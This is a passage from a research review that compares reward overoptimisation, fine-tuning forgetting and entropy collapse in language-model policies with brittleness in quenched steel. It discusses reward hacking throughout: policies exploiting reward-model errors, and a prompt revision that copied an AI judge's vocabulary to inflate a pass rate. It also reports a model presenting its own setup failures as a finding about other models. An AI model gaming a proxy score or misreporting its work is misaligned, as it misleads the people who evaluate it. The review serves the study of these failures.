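The best result comes from choosing among about 147 answers. Choosing among 24 million is no better than taking the first answer the policy writes, even though the proxy score keeps rising. The last row is an extrapolation, since Gao and colleagues devised the formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers and found that it still held in tests with up to 60,000.

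The curve for reinforcement learning peaks much later, because ln d grows slowly. Its peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), which for the same α and β is about 20, or a KL divergence of about 400 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural) instead of 4 for best-of-n. This compares only the shapes of the curves, because the fitted coefficients differ between the methods. The formula also can't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. But reinforcement learning did use far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so KL divergence is a usable measure of optimisation pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing methods.

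Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not overshoot noticeably sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Larger reward models helped by lowering β.

### Why the real score falls

Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 1 point above average in quality. Harder selection therefore keeps raising quality, though only by half as much as it raises the proxy score.

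Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may have learned that length is good in itself. Optimisation then keeps lengthening answers well past the point where more words help.

The distribution shift in overshoot affects the reward model, while the policy keeps receiving the same kinds of prompt. The reward model works well on familiar answers and fails on strange ones, so it is the part that resembles a brittle material, if any part does.

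Wolf and colleagues show the fall on familiar inputs. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy on instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset and tested it on 2,000 unseen instructions from the same dataset. In the first round of training, the gold score dropped steeply once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and ended below zero. Best-of-n also supports this point, since it leaves the developers' original network unchanged. If they pick answers at random instead of by score, the loss disappears.

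### When the curve holds

Later work has shown that the rise and fall is common but not universal. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, the true score has at most one turning point as n increases. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall inevitable in their abstract, but their theorem also allows steady improvement.

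Which of the four occurs depends on where the proxy's errors are. In a simple case from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), the proxy overstates the quality of every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting on it never lowers quality. But an error near the policy's ordinary behaviour can do damage after only a small change to the policy. Distance from the starting policy therefore can't predict the harm by itself.

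Errors confined to the best-scoring answers are especially harmful, because selection favours those answers. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and built a proxy that agreed with the true score except at the top, where higher proxy scores meant lower true ones. They compared plain best-of-n with a gentler rule that picks an answer at random, with better odds for higher scores. With the disagreement limited to the top 5%, the gentler rule already gave a true score about 10% higher when choosing among about 50 answers. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, also found that this kind of softened selection reduces overshoot, most of all when the proxy is poor.

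The shape of the curve doesn't depend on having a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences between answers. It measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

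The amount of preference data limits how far optimisation can usefully go. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly in line with √(ln M), which increases by a factor of only 1.4 as M goes from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested. For the smallest proxy, a formula with ln M and no square root fitted almost equally well, but tests with error-free labels favoured the square root for the larger proxies.

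Their theory gives a ceiling on the real gain. It treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

σ√(2 min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)]).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the ceiling stops rising at about 13 nats. Optimising beyond that point brings no further gain and may do harm.

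Optimising harder does no harm if the proxy is good enough. In Aouad and colleagues' proof, the proxy scores each answer by its expected quality given the comparisons. The average proxy score then equals the average true score, so raising one can't lower the other, and the real gain levels off without falling. Overshoot therefore comes from errors in the reward model, not from optimisation pressure alone.

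Developers can correct some of those errors by collecting new preferences on the policy's latest answers, retraining the reward model and optimising again. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a distance d into k such rounds should add βd ln k to the final gold score, if the coefficients stay the same from round to round. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and found that overshoot shrank, most when they kept the preference data from every round, but some remained with every method they tried.

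Policies that had overshot were hard to repair. When each new round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Weight interpolation between rounds raised the average gold score but did not repair the runs that had overshot most. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach.

Developers can avoid the fall by stopping before the peak, if they know where the peak is. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding it needs a sample of true scores, perhaps from a stronger and more expensive model. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers should therefore accept a principled limit on optimisation. The experiments with gold scores don't refute this, because developers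 usually don't have such scores.

Overshoot has no counterpart to the hardness of quenched steel. Past the peak, the policy gets worse at its own job on the kinds of input it trained on, as if a hardness tester gave rising readings while the metal got softer. Sometimes there is no real gain at any stage. Wahi describes an automatic revision to a working system's prompt that raised the system's pass rate on one criterion, as scored by an AI judge, from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

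Real performance usually rises before the peak, so the premise about the training distribution can hold in that range. But we can't tell from these experiments whether tolerance falls at the same time, because none of them compared familiar prompts with unfamiliar ones.

### Specialisation to a forecast

A policy can fail on unfamiliar inputs even when its score perfectly measures what the designers want. Maier and colleagues call this misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a badly specified goal. Their example is a vision model that learns to recognise insects from natural photographs but fails on unusual backgrounds, because it has learned to associate foliage with insects. This failure resembles the brittleness of steel only in its outcome, and the example shows no sign of a trade-off.

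Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* describes a trade-off in systems that design or evolution has tuned for high output in the face of expected hazards. Such systems become very robust to those hazards but very sensitive to flaws and to hazards that nobody planned for. Carlson and Doyle call this highly optimised tolerance. Manning, Carlson and Doyle later summed up such systems as "robust, yet fragile" in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*.

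Their standard example is a forest on a square grid, where each site either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one site. If that site holds a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it through neighbouring sites. The yield is the fraction of sites that still hold trees afterwards, averaged over the places where the spark might land.

If a forester plants at random, adding trees improves the yield only up to a critical density. Beyond that, one connected cluster of trees stretches across the forest, and a single spark can burn most of it. A forester who knows where sparks are likely can plant much more densely by leaving lines of empty sites as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle simulated this on a 32-by-32 grid. They added one tree at a time, always at the site that gave the highest expected yield, and reached yields above 0.9. The firebreaks ended up closer together where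 sparks were more common.

This layout performs well only if the forecast is right. If a forester plans for sparks concentrated in one area and they fall evenly instead, large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire through. A randomly planted forest has a lower yield but neither weakness, because its fires follow the same statistics wherever the sparks land and small changes to the planting make no difference. Carlson and Doyle stress that the model is not a realistic account of forestry.

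### A forest with two halves

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the model, and in one dimension it is simple enough to work by hand. Take a strip of forest of length 1 and let each firebreak cost 0.001 of the yield. Where the spark density is p, patches of length s lose ps to fire per unit length, on average, and their firebreaks cost 0.001/s. Longer patches mean bigger fires, and shorter ones mean more firebreaks. The total is smallest when

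s = √(0.001/p).

Suppose the forester expects 95% of sparks in the left half. The spark density is 1.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, so the best patches are 0.023 long on the left and 0.1 long on the right. Fires and firebreaks each take about 0.027, which leaves a yield of 0.946. An even layout has patches 0.032 long throughout and yields 0.937.

The table compares these two layouts with a third that suits a milder forecast. The last two columns show the yield when 95% of sparks fall on the left and when 95% fall on the right.

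| Share of sparks the layout allows for on the left | Patch length, left | Patch length, right | Yield, 95% on the left | Yield, 95% on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (even layout) | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| 80% | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.944 | 0.921 |
| 95% | 0.023 | 0.100 | 0.946 | 0.877 |

Making the layout more specialised raises the yield under the expected pattern but lowers it under the reversed pattern. Full specialisation gains about 0.010 over the even layout if the forecast is right and loses about 0.060 if the pattern is reversed. The specialised layout does better than the even one only while more than about 82% of sparks land on the left, so even a partly wrong forecast can remove its advantage.

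Most of the loss comes from the last stage of specialisation. Moving from the 80% layout to the 95% layout raises the expected yield by less than 0.003 but lowers the yield under the reversed pattern by 0.044. This fits a common engineering practice that Carlson and Doyle mention, which is to "back off from the peak yield" and accept slightly less output for more protection.

In this small example, a flaw in the layout matters less than a change in the spark pattern. If one firebreak in the specialised layout fails, two patches merge, and the average yield under the expected spark pattern falls by only 0.002. The worst case changes more, because a fire on the right could then burn 0.2 of the forest instead of 0.1.

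### Giving up a little yield

Even with a perfect forecast, a layout that maximises average yield leaves some very large patches, and a spark eventually lands in one. Newman and colleagues therefore looked for layouts for a forester who wants to avoid disasters. They maximised the average of (1 − s)^α/α, where s is the size of the fire, instead of the average yield. With α = 1, this minimises the average loss for a given total length of firebreak. Lower values of α give extra weight to large losses.

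They tried this on a grid of 128 by 128 sites. The mean yield was 0.904 with no risk aversion, 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5. Risk aversion reduced the yield slightly, but large fires became much rarer and a fire could no longer destroy the whole forest. They warn in a footnote that the loss of yield could be larger in other versions of the model.

They also conjectured, but did not test, that risk-averse layouts would cope better with flaws and with changed spark patterns because their largest patches are smaller. In the forest with two halves, their formula supports this for changed sparks. With the same number of firebreaks and α = −5, the patches on the right shrink from 0.100 to 0.086. The yield drops by less than 0.001 under the expected pattern and rises from 0.877 to 0.891 under the reversed pattern. This is one toy case, and the even layout still does much better under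 the reversed pattern, at 0.937.

### How far the forest resembles steel

Unlike an overshooting policy, a specialised forest really does better under the expected conditions. A policy could make the same kind of trade, with its training distribution in place of the spark forecast. Training weights each kind of input by how often it appears, so a mistake on a rare input has little effect on the training objective. Training may therefore leave a policy weak on rare inputs, much as the forester leaves large patches where few sparks fall.

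The forest has a trade-off only because firebreaks cost something. Every loss in the example with two halves is proportional to the square root of that cost. If firebreaks cost a hundredth as much, the specialised layout would do only 0.006 worse than the even one under a reversed forecast, instead of 0.060 worse. A large neural network may have enough spare capacity to handle rare inputs without doing worse on common ones, in which case the forest would be a poor guide to it. Only measurements on real policies can settle the question.

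Even if policies do make this exchange, its cause differs from that of brittleness in steel. The forest is fragile because its layout fits a forecast, and only when that forecast is wrong. Quenching produces the same martensite whether the bar will become a file or an axle, and the untempered bar cracks easily in either use, so its brittleness doesn't depend on a wrong forecast.

An engineer does rely on a forecast when choosing a heat treatment for steel. The choice between the two treatments of 4340 steel, for example, depends on the kind of flaw the part is likely to have. An engineer who guesses wrong is in much the same position as the forester. But the engineer uses the forecast to choose between finished materials, whereas training builds the forecast into the policy itself.

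This difference affects the remedy. Tempering makes a quenched bar tougher without anyone having to predict how it will crack. The forester has to move the firebreaks, which means either getting a better forecast or relying less on the old one. For a policy, the closest equivalent is training on a wider range of inputs. That might work very well, but unlike tempering, it would work by correcting the forecast.

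## Whether training on a narrow task costs performance on unfamiliar inputs

The forest model gives a reason why a policy might lose tolerance as it specialises, but only experiments on real policies can show whether this happens. To support the third premise, they must show that a single model's real performance rises on familiar inputs during training while it falls on unfamiliar ones.

Some experiments test an altered version of the trained task, as Sawada and Kasahara did when they moved the camera. Others test unrelated skills that the model had before fine-tuning, and researchers call the loss of such skills forgetting. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. For example, a robot policy might still work with a new camera angle but no longer be able to open a drawer.

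### A card game with a changed rule

The closest match to the premise comes from a card game. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained language models to combine the numbers on four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. (In the title, SFT is fine-tuning by imitation, and OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training. In the shifted test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The models learned by imitating worked solutions, and the researchers tested them at many checkpoints along the way. One run went like this:

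| Checkpoint | Correct under the training rule | Correct under the changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 16.2% |
| 300 | 37.2% | 16.2% |
| 500 | 45.7% | 10.7% |
| 800 | 64.0% | 6.0% |
| 1,200 | 76.1% | 4.7% |

The test had 234 hands, so the model's correct answers rose from 58 to 178 under the training rule and fell from 38 to 11 under the changed one. Chance could move a score by four or five percentage points in a test of this size, but not by this much. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the fall under the changed rule either, because the model kept improving on new hands under the training rule. A developer who tested only on those hands would have missed the fall.

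A second run, with the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, gave a weaker result. Accuracy under the training rule rose from 20.1% to 67.5%. Accuracy under the changed rule fell from 19.7% to 12.8%, but it fluctuated and was back at 18.0% three checkpoints before the end.

The changed rule is an unusually hard test because it contradicts the training, whereas a moved camera is unfamiliar to a robot policy but contradicts nothing it has learned. A policy that has learned to count every king as 10 will get a hand with a king wrong once kings count as 13, however good its arithmetic. Jin and colleagues attribute part of the drop in performance to this habit.

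The models also couldn't do the shifted task when training began. At checkpoint 10 of one run, the model got no hands right under the changed rule, mainly because the checking program couldn't read the format of four fifths of its steps. By checkpoint 100 it got about 17% right. Imitation training therefore built up the ability before removing most of it. In this game, accuracy under the changed rule peaked about 13% of the way through imitation training for Llama-3.2-11B, an open model from Meta, and 15% for Qwen. In the other two tasks, street navigation and matrix arithmetic, the peak came anywhere from a third of the way through to almost the end, so developers can't assume it will come early.

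Jin and colleagues looked for a change inside the network that accompanies the loss. Each layer multiplies its input by large grids of parameters, and a standard decomposition splits each grid into directions and their strengths. The researchers reset either the strengths or the directions to their values at an earlier checkpoint, then retested the model. Resetting the directions had a large effect, but resetting the strengths had almost none. In Llama, resetting the first ten and last five layers restored accuracy under the changed rule. Accuracy under the training rule dropped sharply when the reset covered the first 30 layers. Resetting had little effect on Qwen's accuracy under the changed rule.

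Jin and colleagues then trained a model while blocking changes along the most important directions. At checkpoint 800 it got 11.5% of hands right under the changed rule, compared with 6.0% without the block, and it did no worse under the training rule. Under the changed rule, it did better at 9 of 12 checkpoints but still lost half its accuracy by the end. They call the method preliminary. If it holds up, a developer can preserve some of a model's tolerance for changed rules without hurting its performance on the trained task, which suggests that at least part of the loss is avoidable.

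### Image classifiers

Earlier work on image recognition is often taken as evidence that training on a narrow task worsens performance on unfamiliar inputs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting networks that had already learned general visual features to new tasks. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. Linear probing adjusts only the last layer, which turns the features into an answer. Averaged over ten pairs of familiar and shifted datasets, full fine-tuning scored 85% on familiar images and linear probing 83%. On shifted images, full fine-tuning scored 59% and linear probing 66%.

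Kumar and colleagues explain the gap with a network that has only two inputs. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is zero in every training example. The pretrained feature is 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂, so the last layer only has to multiply it by 1.41. Linear probing finds that multiplier and gets every input right. Full fine-tuning changes the multiplier and the feature at the same time. Because x₂ is always zero in training, the feature's weight on x₂ stays at 0.71 while its weight on x₁ grows. If the multiplier starts at zero, training stops when the weight on x₁ has reached 1.13 and the multiplier 0.88. The network then predicts x₁ + 0.62x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.

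But the fully fine-tuned network still improved on unfamiliar inputs. It began by predicting zero for everything, and its error on x₂ shrank throughout training. The example shows that full fine-tuning can generalise worse than a gentler method, not that it makes a working policy worse. The same limit applies to the comparison of 59% with 66%, because neither method started with a last layer that could do the task. Training did damage the feature, which no longer weighs the two inputs equally.

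Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning could also do better on shifted images when the shift was small or the pretrained features were poor. They avoided the trade-off by training the last layer first and then the whole network. In the two-input example, the multiplier is then already right when full fine-tuning begins, so training doesn't distort the feature. On the real datasets, this method scored 1 point higher than full fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points higher on shifted ones.

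*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) provides the broadest evidence against the premise that training on a narrow task costs performance on unfamiliar inputs. It compared large numbers of classifiers on familiar and shifted versions of the same task, using everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. In most cases, the models that did better on familiar images also did better on shifted ones, and the results fell close to a straight line once the axes were rescaled. Models trained for longer moved up the same line. Further training can therefore improve a model's accuracy on shifted images even when that accuracy is far lower than its accuracy on familiar ones.

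Miller and colleagues reported exceptions themselves, including some artificial distortions and tissue slides from different hospitals. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data can reverse the relationship if the inputs also contain many irrelevant details. A model can fit a wrong label only by memorising some of those details. This does little harm while the details stay as they were in training, but under a shift they change and cause errors. The cause in that case is bad data, which is more like sulphur and phosphorus impurities in steel than like the quench.

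In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that if the two accuracies always rise together on a benchmark, its shift probably doesn't break the shortcuts that models learn, such as recognising insects by the foliage behind them. The card game's changed rule does break a learned shortcut, which may be why its result differs so much from Miller and colleagues'.

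### Maths training and other skills

Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen models of two sizes on a public collection of worked maths solutions and tested them on benchmarks outside maths. Both sizes had their best average score on these benchmarks before this training, so the later losses were of abilities the models already had. The 3-billion-parameter model's score for following instructions fell from 54.2 before training to 51.8, 47.3, 44.5, 42.9 and finally 39.4 at successive checkpoints. Its score on a knowledge test fell less steadily, from 52.9 to 42.9.

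At the checkpoint the researchers chose for comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model had gained 1.3 points on maths problems, with a single attempt at each, but lost 4.2 points on the other benchmarks. The smaller model had lost 1 point on maths and 4.4 points on the other benchmarks. Quenching makes steel harder as well as more brittle, so the smaller model's loss on both measures fits the comparison poorly.

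A larger experiment did produce a big gain. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B on maths problems alone. One copy imitated the full written reasoning of a stronger model. Another copy learned the same problems by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The scores are averages over four benchmarks each:

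| | Maths | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The 51.0 is the mean of the four scores that Huan and colleagues list. Their printed average, 60.0, doesn't match those scores.)

Training by imitation sharply lowered performance on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. Reinforcement learning raised the maths score further and improved performance on everything else too. If high performance on a narrow task necessarily made a model worse at unfamiliar tasks, the model with the higher maths score should have declined more on the other tasks.

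Some of the apparent loss may be due more to the format of the model's answers than to its ability. After imitation training, the model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can detect invented facts in a text. Guessing yes or no would score about 50%. A model that scores so far below chance has probably stopped answering in the required format, perhaps because it writes out long reasoning for every question. The original model also scored below 50%, so format was a problem even before training. A useless answer fails the user whatever the reason, but a formatting habit may be much easier to correct than missing knowledge.

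Huan and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared more than 20 published models. Those trained by reinforcement learning usually carried their maths gains over to other tasks, while those trained by imitation often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. The models also differed in many ways besides training method, and the index used to compare them, which divides the relative gain elsewhere by the relative gain in maths, can mislead. One imitation-trained copy of Qwen3-14B scored +741 for other reasoning tasks, mostly because a single benchmark rose from 10.7 to 69.3 while the maths gain was small.

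Such results are often summarised by the title of a 2025 study by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They devised the card game with the changed rule, and a navigation task in which directions such as "north" become "left" or "right" in the shifted test. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the changed conditions by 3.5 points in the text version of the card game and by 11 points in text navigation. It also raised accuracy under the training conditions. Jin and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning did better than the final checkpoint from imitation training, but an earlier imitation checkpoint usually did at least as well as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning after imitation mostly recovered the performance lost in the later part of imitation training.

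Reinforcement learning can also do damage itself. When Jin and colleagues started it from the two latest card-game checkpoints of Qwen, accuracy rose by about 6 points under the training rule and fell by 3 to 6 under the changed rule. They also applied it to the original 7-billion-parameter model with no imitation first. After 400 steps, the maths scores had risen by 1 to 5 points, but a safety score had fallen from 74.5 to 6.5. The score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, had fallen from 33.9 to 15.2, which is again worse than guessing. Huan and colleagues succeeded with a model twice as large, but nobody has shown which of the many differences between the two experiments mattered.

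### How far the policy moves

The distance a policy moves from its starting point may matter more than the training method. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned dozens of models with different settings on maths, science questions and software tool use. They also trained a robot policy to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss of old skills. Models trained by imitation reached similar scores on the new task but lost many of their old skills, most of all in maths.

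What predicted the forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained policies, measured on inputs from the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues used the divergence in the opposite order to the usual gauge of optimisation pressure. With Q again standing for the policy before training and P for the policy afterwards, their measure is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x)/P(x)].

The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters when a policy stops giving an answer it used to give. If the original policy Q chooses between two answers with even odds, and the new policy P chooses the first 99% of the time, D(P‖Q) is 0.64 nats and can never exceed 0.69, however strong the preference becomes. D(Q‖P) is 1.61 nats and grows without limit as the probability of the second answer approaches zero.

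In a small experiment with images of digits, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. For language models it accounted for 71%, and Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the rest to measurement noise. In the digit task, they could also work out which correct labels would change the network least, and imitating those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So imitation is harmful only when its examples move the policy far from what it already does. Reinforcement learning avoids most of this because the policy trains on its own answers.

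This result weakens the third premise considerably. Many policies can get the same score on a new task yet differ widely in how much they have forgotten, much as two batches of 4340 steel with the same yield strength can differ in toughness. But Shenfeld and colleagues tested old skills, not altered versions of the new task, so a policy that stays close to its starting point might keep its old skills and still fail when the can has an unfamiliar shape.

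*TurtleAI* (2026), a study of models that write small programs to redraw a picture, shows why it helps to test fine-tuned models on both altered versions of the trained task and related skills. It reports that fine-tuning consistently improved performance on the trained kind of picture. On hand-drawn versions, fine-tuning brought noticeable gains to weaker models but little benefit to a stronger one with 72 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models got clearly worse at ordinary programming tests, the smallest most of all.

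In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to grade written answers and tested it on a different set of grading tasks after one, two and three passes through the training data. The model became slightly better at judging qualities such as conciseness and readability, but worse at judging most others, including factual accuracy.

The direction of the effect can even depend on the starting model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took copies of a language model from different points in its initial training and fine-tuned each on the same insecure computer code. Earlier work had found that training on such code can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some copies became measurably more harmful, but others became slightly safer, and the effect switched back and forth as the initial training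 went on. A steelmaker would not expect the same quench to embrittle one bar and toughen another from a slightly later stage of the same process.

### Lost variety as lost ductility

Ductility, how far a metal can stretch before it breaks, usually accompanies toughness. The closest equivalent in a policy may be the range of answers it might give to the same input. Training often narrows this range, and one might expect a policy with few answers to have no alternative when its most probable one fails.

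Researchers measure variety as entropy:

H = −Σ P(x) ln P(x).

A policy that chooses between two answers at even odds has an entropy of 0.69. The entropy falls to 0.33 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, to 0.06 when they are 99% and 1%, and to zero when the policy always gives the same answer.

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a regular link between the entropy of a model's outputs and its score R during reinforcement learning:

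R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and kind of task. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, chosen for illustration, the score is 0.16 at an entropy of 1, 0.37 at 0.5 and 0.48 at 0.1. At zero entropy it reaches its ceiling, b − a, or 0.50. A model that has used up most of its variety therefore has little left to gain from more training of the same kind. *PEAR* (2025), a paper on making models reason more briefly, summarises the cause that Cui and colleagues identified: entropy falls when training reinforces answers that were already likely and turn out better than expected.

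The formula looks like the closest match in this literature to steel's trade-off between hardness and ductility, since one quantity rises as the other falls in the same model. But both quantities are measured on familiar kinds of problem, so the formula doesn't show what happens on unfamiliar ones. It also describes only training runs in which nobody took steps to preserve entropy.

Losing variety harms performance more visibly when a model can try a problem many times. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose an untrained model has a 5% chance on every problem in a set, while a trained one has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt, the trained model solves 54% of the set and the untrained model 5%. With ten attempts, the trained model solves 60% and the untrained model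 40%. From 18 attempts onwards, the untrained model solves more, and with 100 it solves over 99%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the models they started from when both had few attempts, but worse when both had many. They concluded that the training had mainly made the models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find.

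*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, responds to that conclusion. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, and used a penalty on KL divergence to keep its entropy from collapsing. On a range of tasks, the trained model outperformed the original whether given few attempts or many, and it solved some problems that the original never solved. But they trained it on maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following together. The result shows that long training needn't eliminate variety, but it leaves open what long training on one narrow task would do.

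### Whether lost variety predicts failure

Jin and colleagues ran maths experiments that allow a rough check on whether a model that loses variety also loses tolerance. They scored the models by their average over single attempts and by whether any of 4 to 16 attempts succeeded. If a model's answers become less varied, the first score should rise more than the second.

| Model and stage | Maths, single attempt | Maths, any of several attempts | Benchmarks outside maths |
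|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, original | 36.5 | 59.7 | 55.3 |
| After imitation | 37.8 | 62.5 | 51.1 |
| After later reinforcement learning | 43.2 | 62.9 | 54.6 |
| 3 billion parameters, original | 26.7 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| After imitation | 25.7 | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| After later reinforcement learning | 27.7 | 50.8 | 43.6 |

A loss of variety doesn't look like the cause of the lower scores outside maths in this experiment. Imitation helped both models more over several attempts than at a single one, so their maths answers had probably become more varied, yet their scores outside maths fell by over 4 points. Reinforcement learning then helped mostly at a single attempt, as we would expect if answers had become less varied, and the scores outside maths rose. The experiment covered only two models, though, and success over several attempts is an indirect measure of variety.

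A model's entropy can fall because the model has become rightly more certain. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on Arabic and tested them in a range of languages. Entropy rose in every language for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with almost no gain in accuracy. For the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, entropy fell in every language, and the model also put more probability on the correct answers.

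Entropy also falls faster on familiar prompts than on unfamiliar ones during reinforcement learning, according to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025). A trained model may therefore keep more of its variety on unfamiliar inputs, where a lack of it would reduce tolerance. The paper did find one symptom that resembles brittleness. The further entropy had collapsed, the worse the models' confidence matched their accuracy, so a wrong answer was less likely to come with a warning, as with the Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program.

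The comparison with ductility is also imperfect because metal yields at a crack tip by itself once the stress is high enough, while a policy normally gives only one answer. The other answers it could give help only if something such as a proof checker or a set of software tests can reject the first and trigger another attempt. Some failures may also rule out a second attempt, as when a robot knocks a bottle off a table.

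### High benchmark scores and real work

Developers may train the newest models towards benchmarks, which also raises the question of how well those models tolerate unfamiliar inputs. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on tasks taken from its own daily work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

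The test can't show whether the shortfall is a form of brittleness, with high benchmark scores corresponding to hardness. Outsiders know little about what the models trained on, so they can't tell which tasks were unfamiliar to which model. Epoch also tested six different models, not one model at successive stages of training, so the shortfall can't show that training lowered any model's performance. To show that, Epoch would need several checkpoints from a single training run, which normally only the developer has.

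The tasks differ from benchmarks in ways other than familiarity. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes work such as designing graphics and planning research projects, where a model has to gather context, use tools and exercise judgement. Human graders score the result against a list of requirements. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models. Poor judgement could cause such a serious mistake on a familiar task too.

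A single index can hide large differences in what models are good at. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. In October, Hong and colleagues found that both models met 65% of the requirements on Epoch's work tasks on average. The models they tested generally did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended tasks requiring judgement, but that difference may have nothing to do with how familiar the tasks were.

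## Whether strong performance protects against deliberately chosen inputs

A policy can do well on almost everything it meets, including unfamiliar inputs, and still fail badly against an attacker who searches for the most harmful input. A robot policy that still works after its camera is moved, for example, has handled an unfamiliar input, but not one that someone chose to make it fail.

An unfamiliar input is more like a blunt notch in steel, and a deliberately chosen one is more like a sharp crack, which concentrates the load on a tiny region of metal. Which of two treatments made 4340 steel tougher depended on whether the flaw was a crack or a notch, so a policy that handles one kind of input may not handle the other. The analogy is loose, because a loaded bar breaks at its worst crack without anyone looking for it, whereas a policy's worst input may never come up unless someone searches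 for it.

Ordinary training lowers a policy's average error. To resist attack, training has to lower the average of the worst error an attacker can cause:

E[max L(x + a, y)],

where x is an input, y is its correct label, L is the error, and the maximum covers every alteration a that the attacker is allowed to make. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. The alterations can be tiny. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained a classifier in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It got 93.8% of new pictures right, but none of them once an attack could change each pixel by up to 3% of its range.

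In a game, the attacker is the opponent, and the usual measure of weakness is exploitability. For a pair of strategies π in a two-player game, it is

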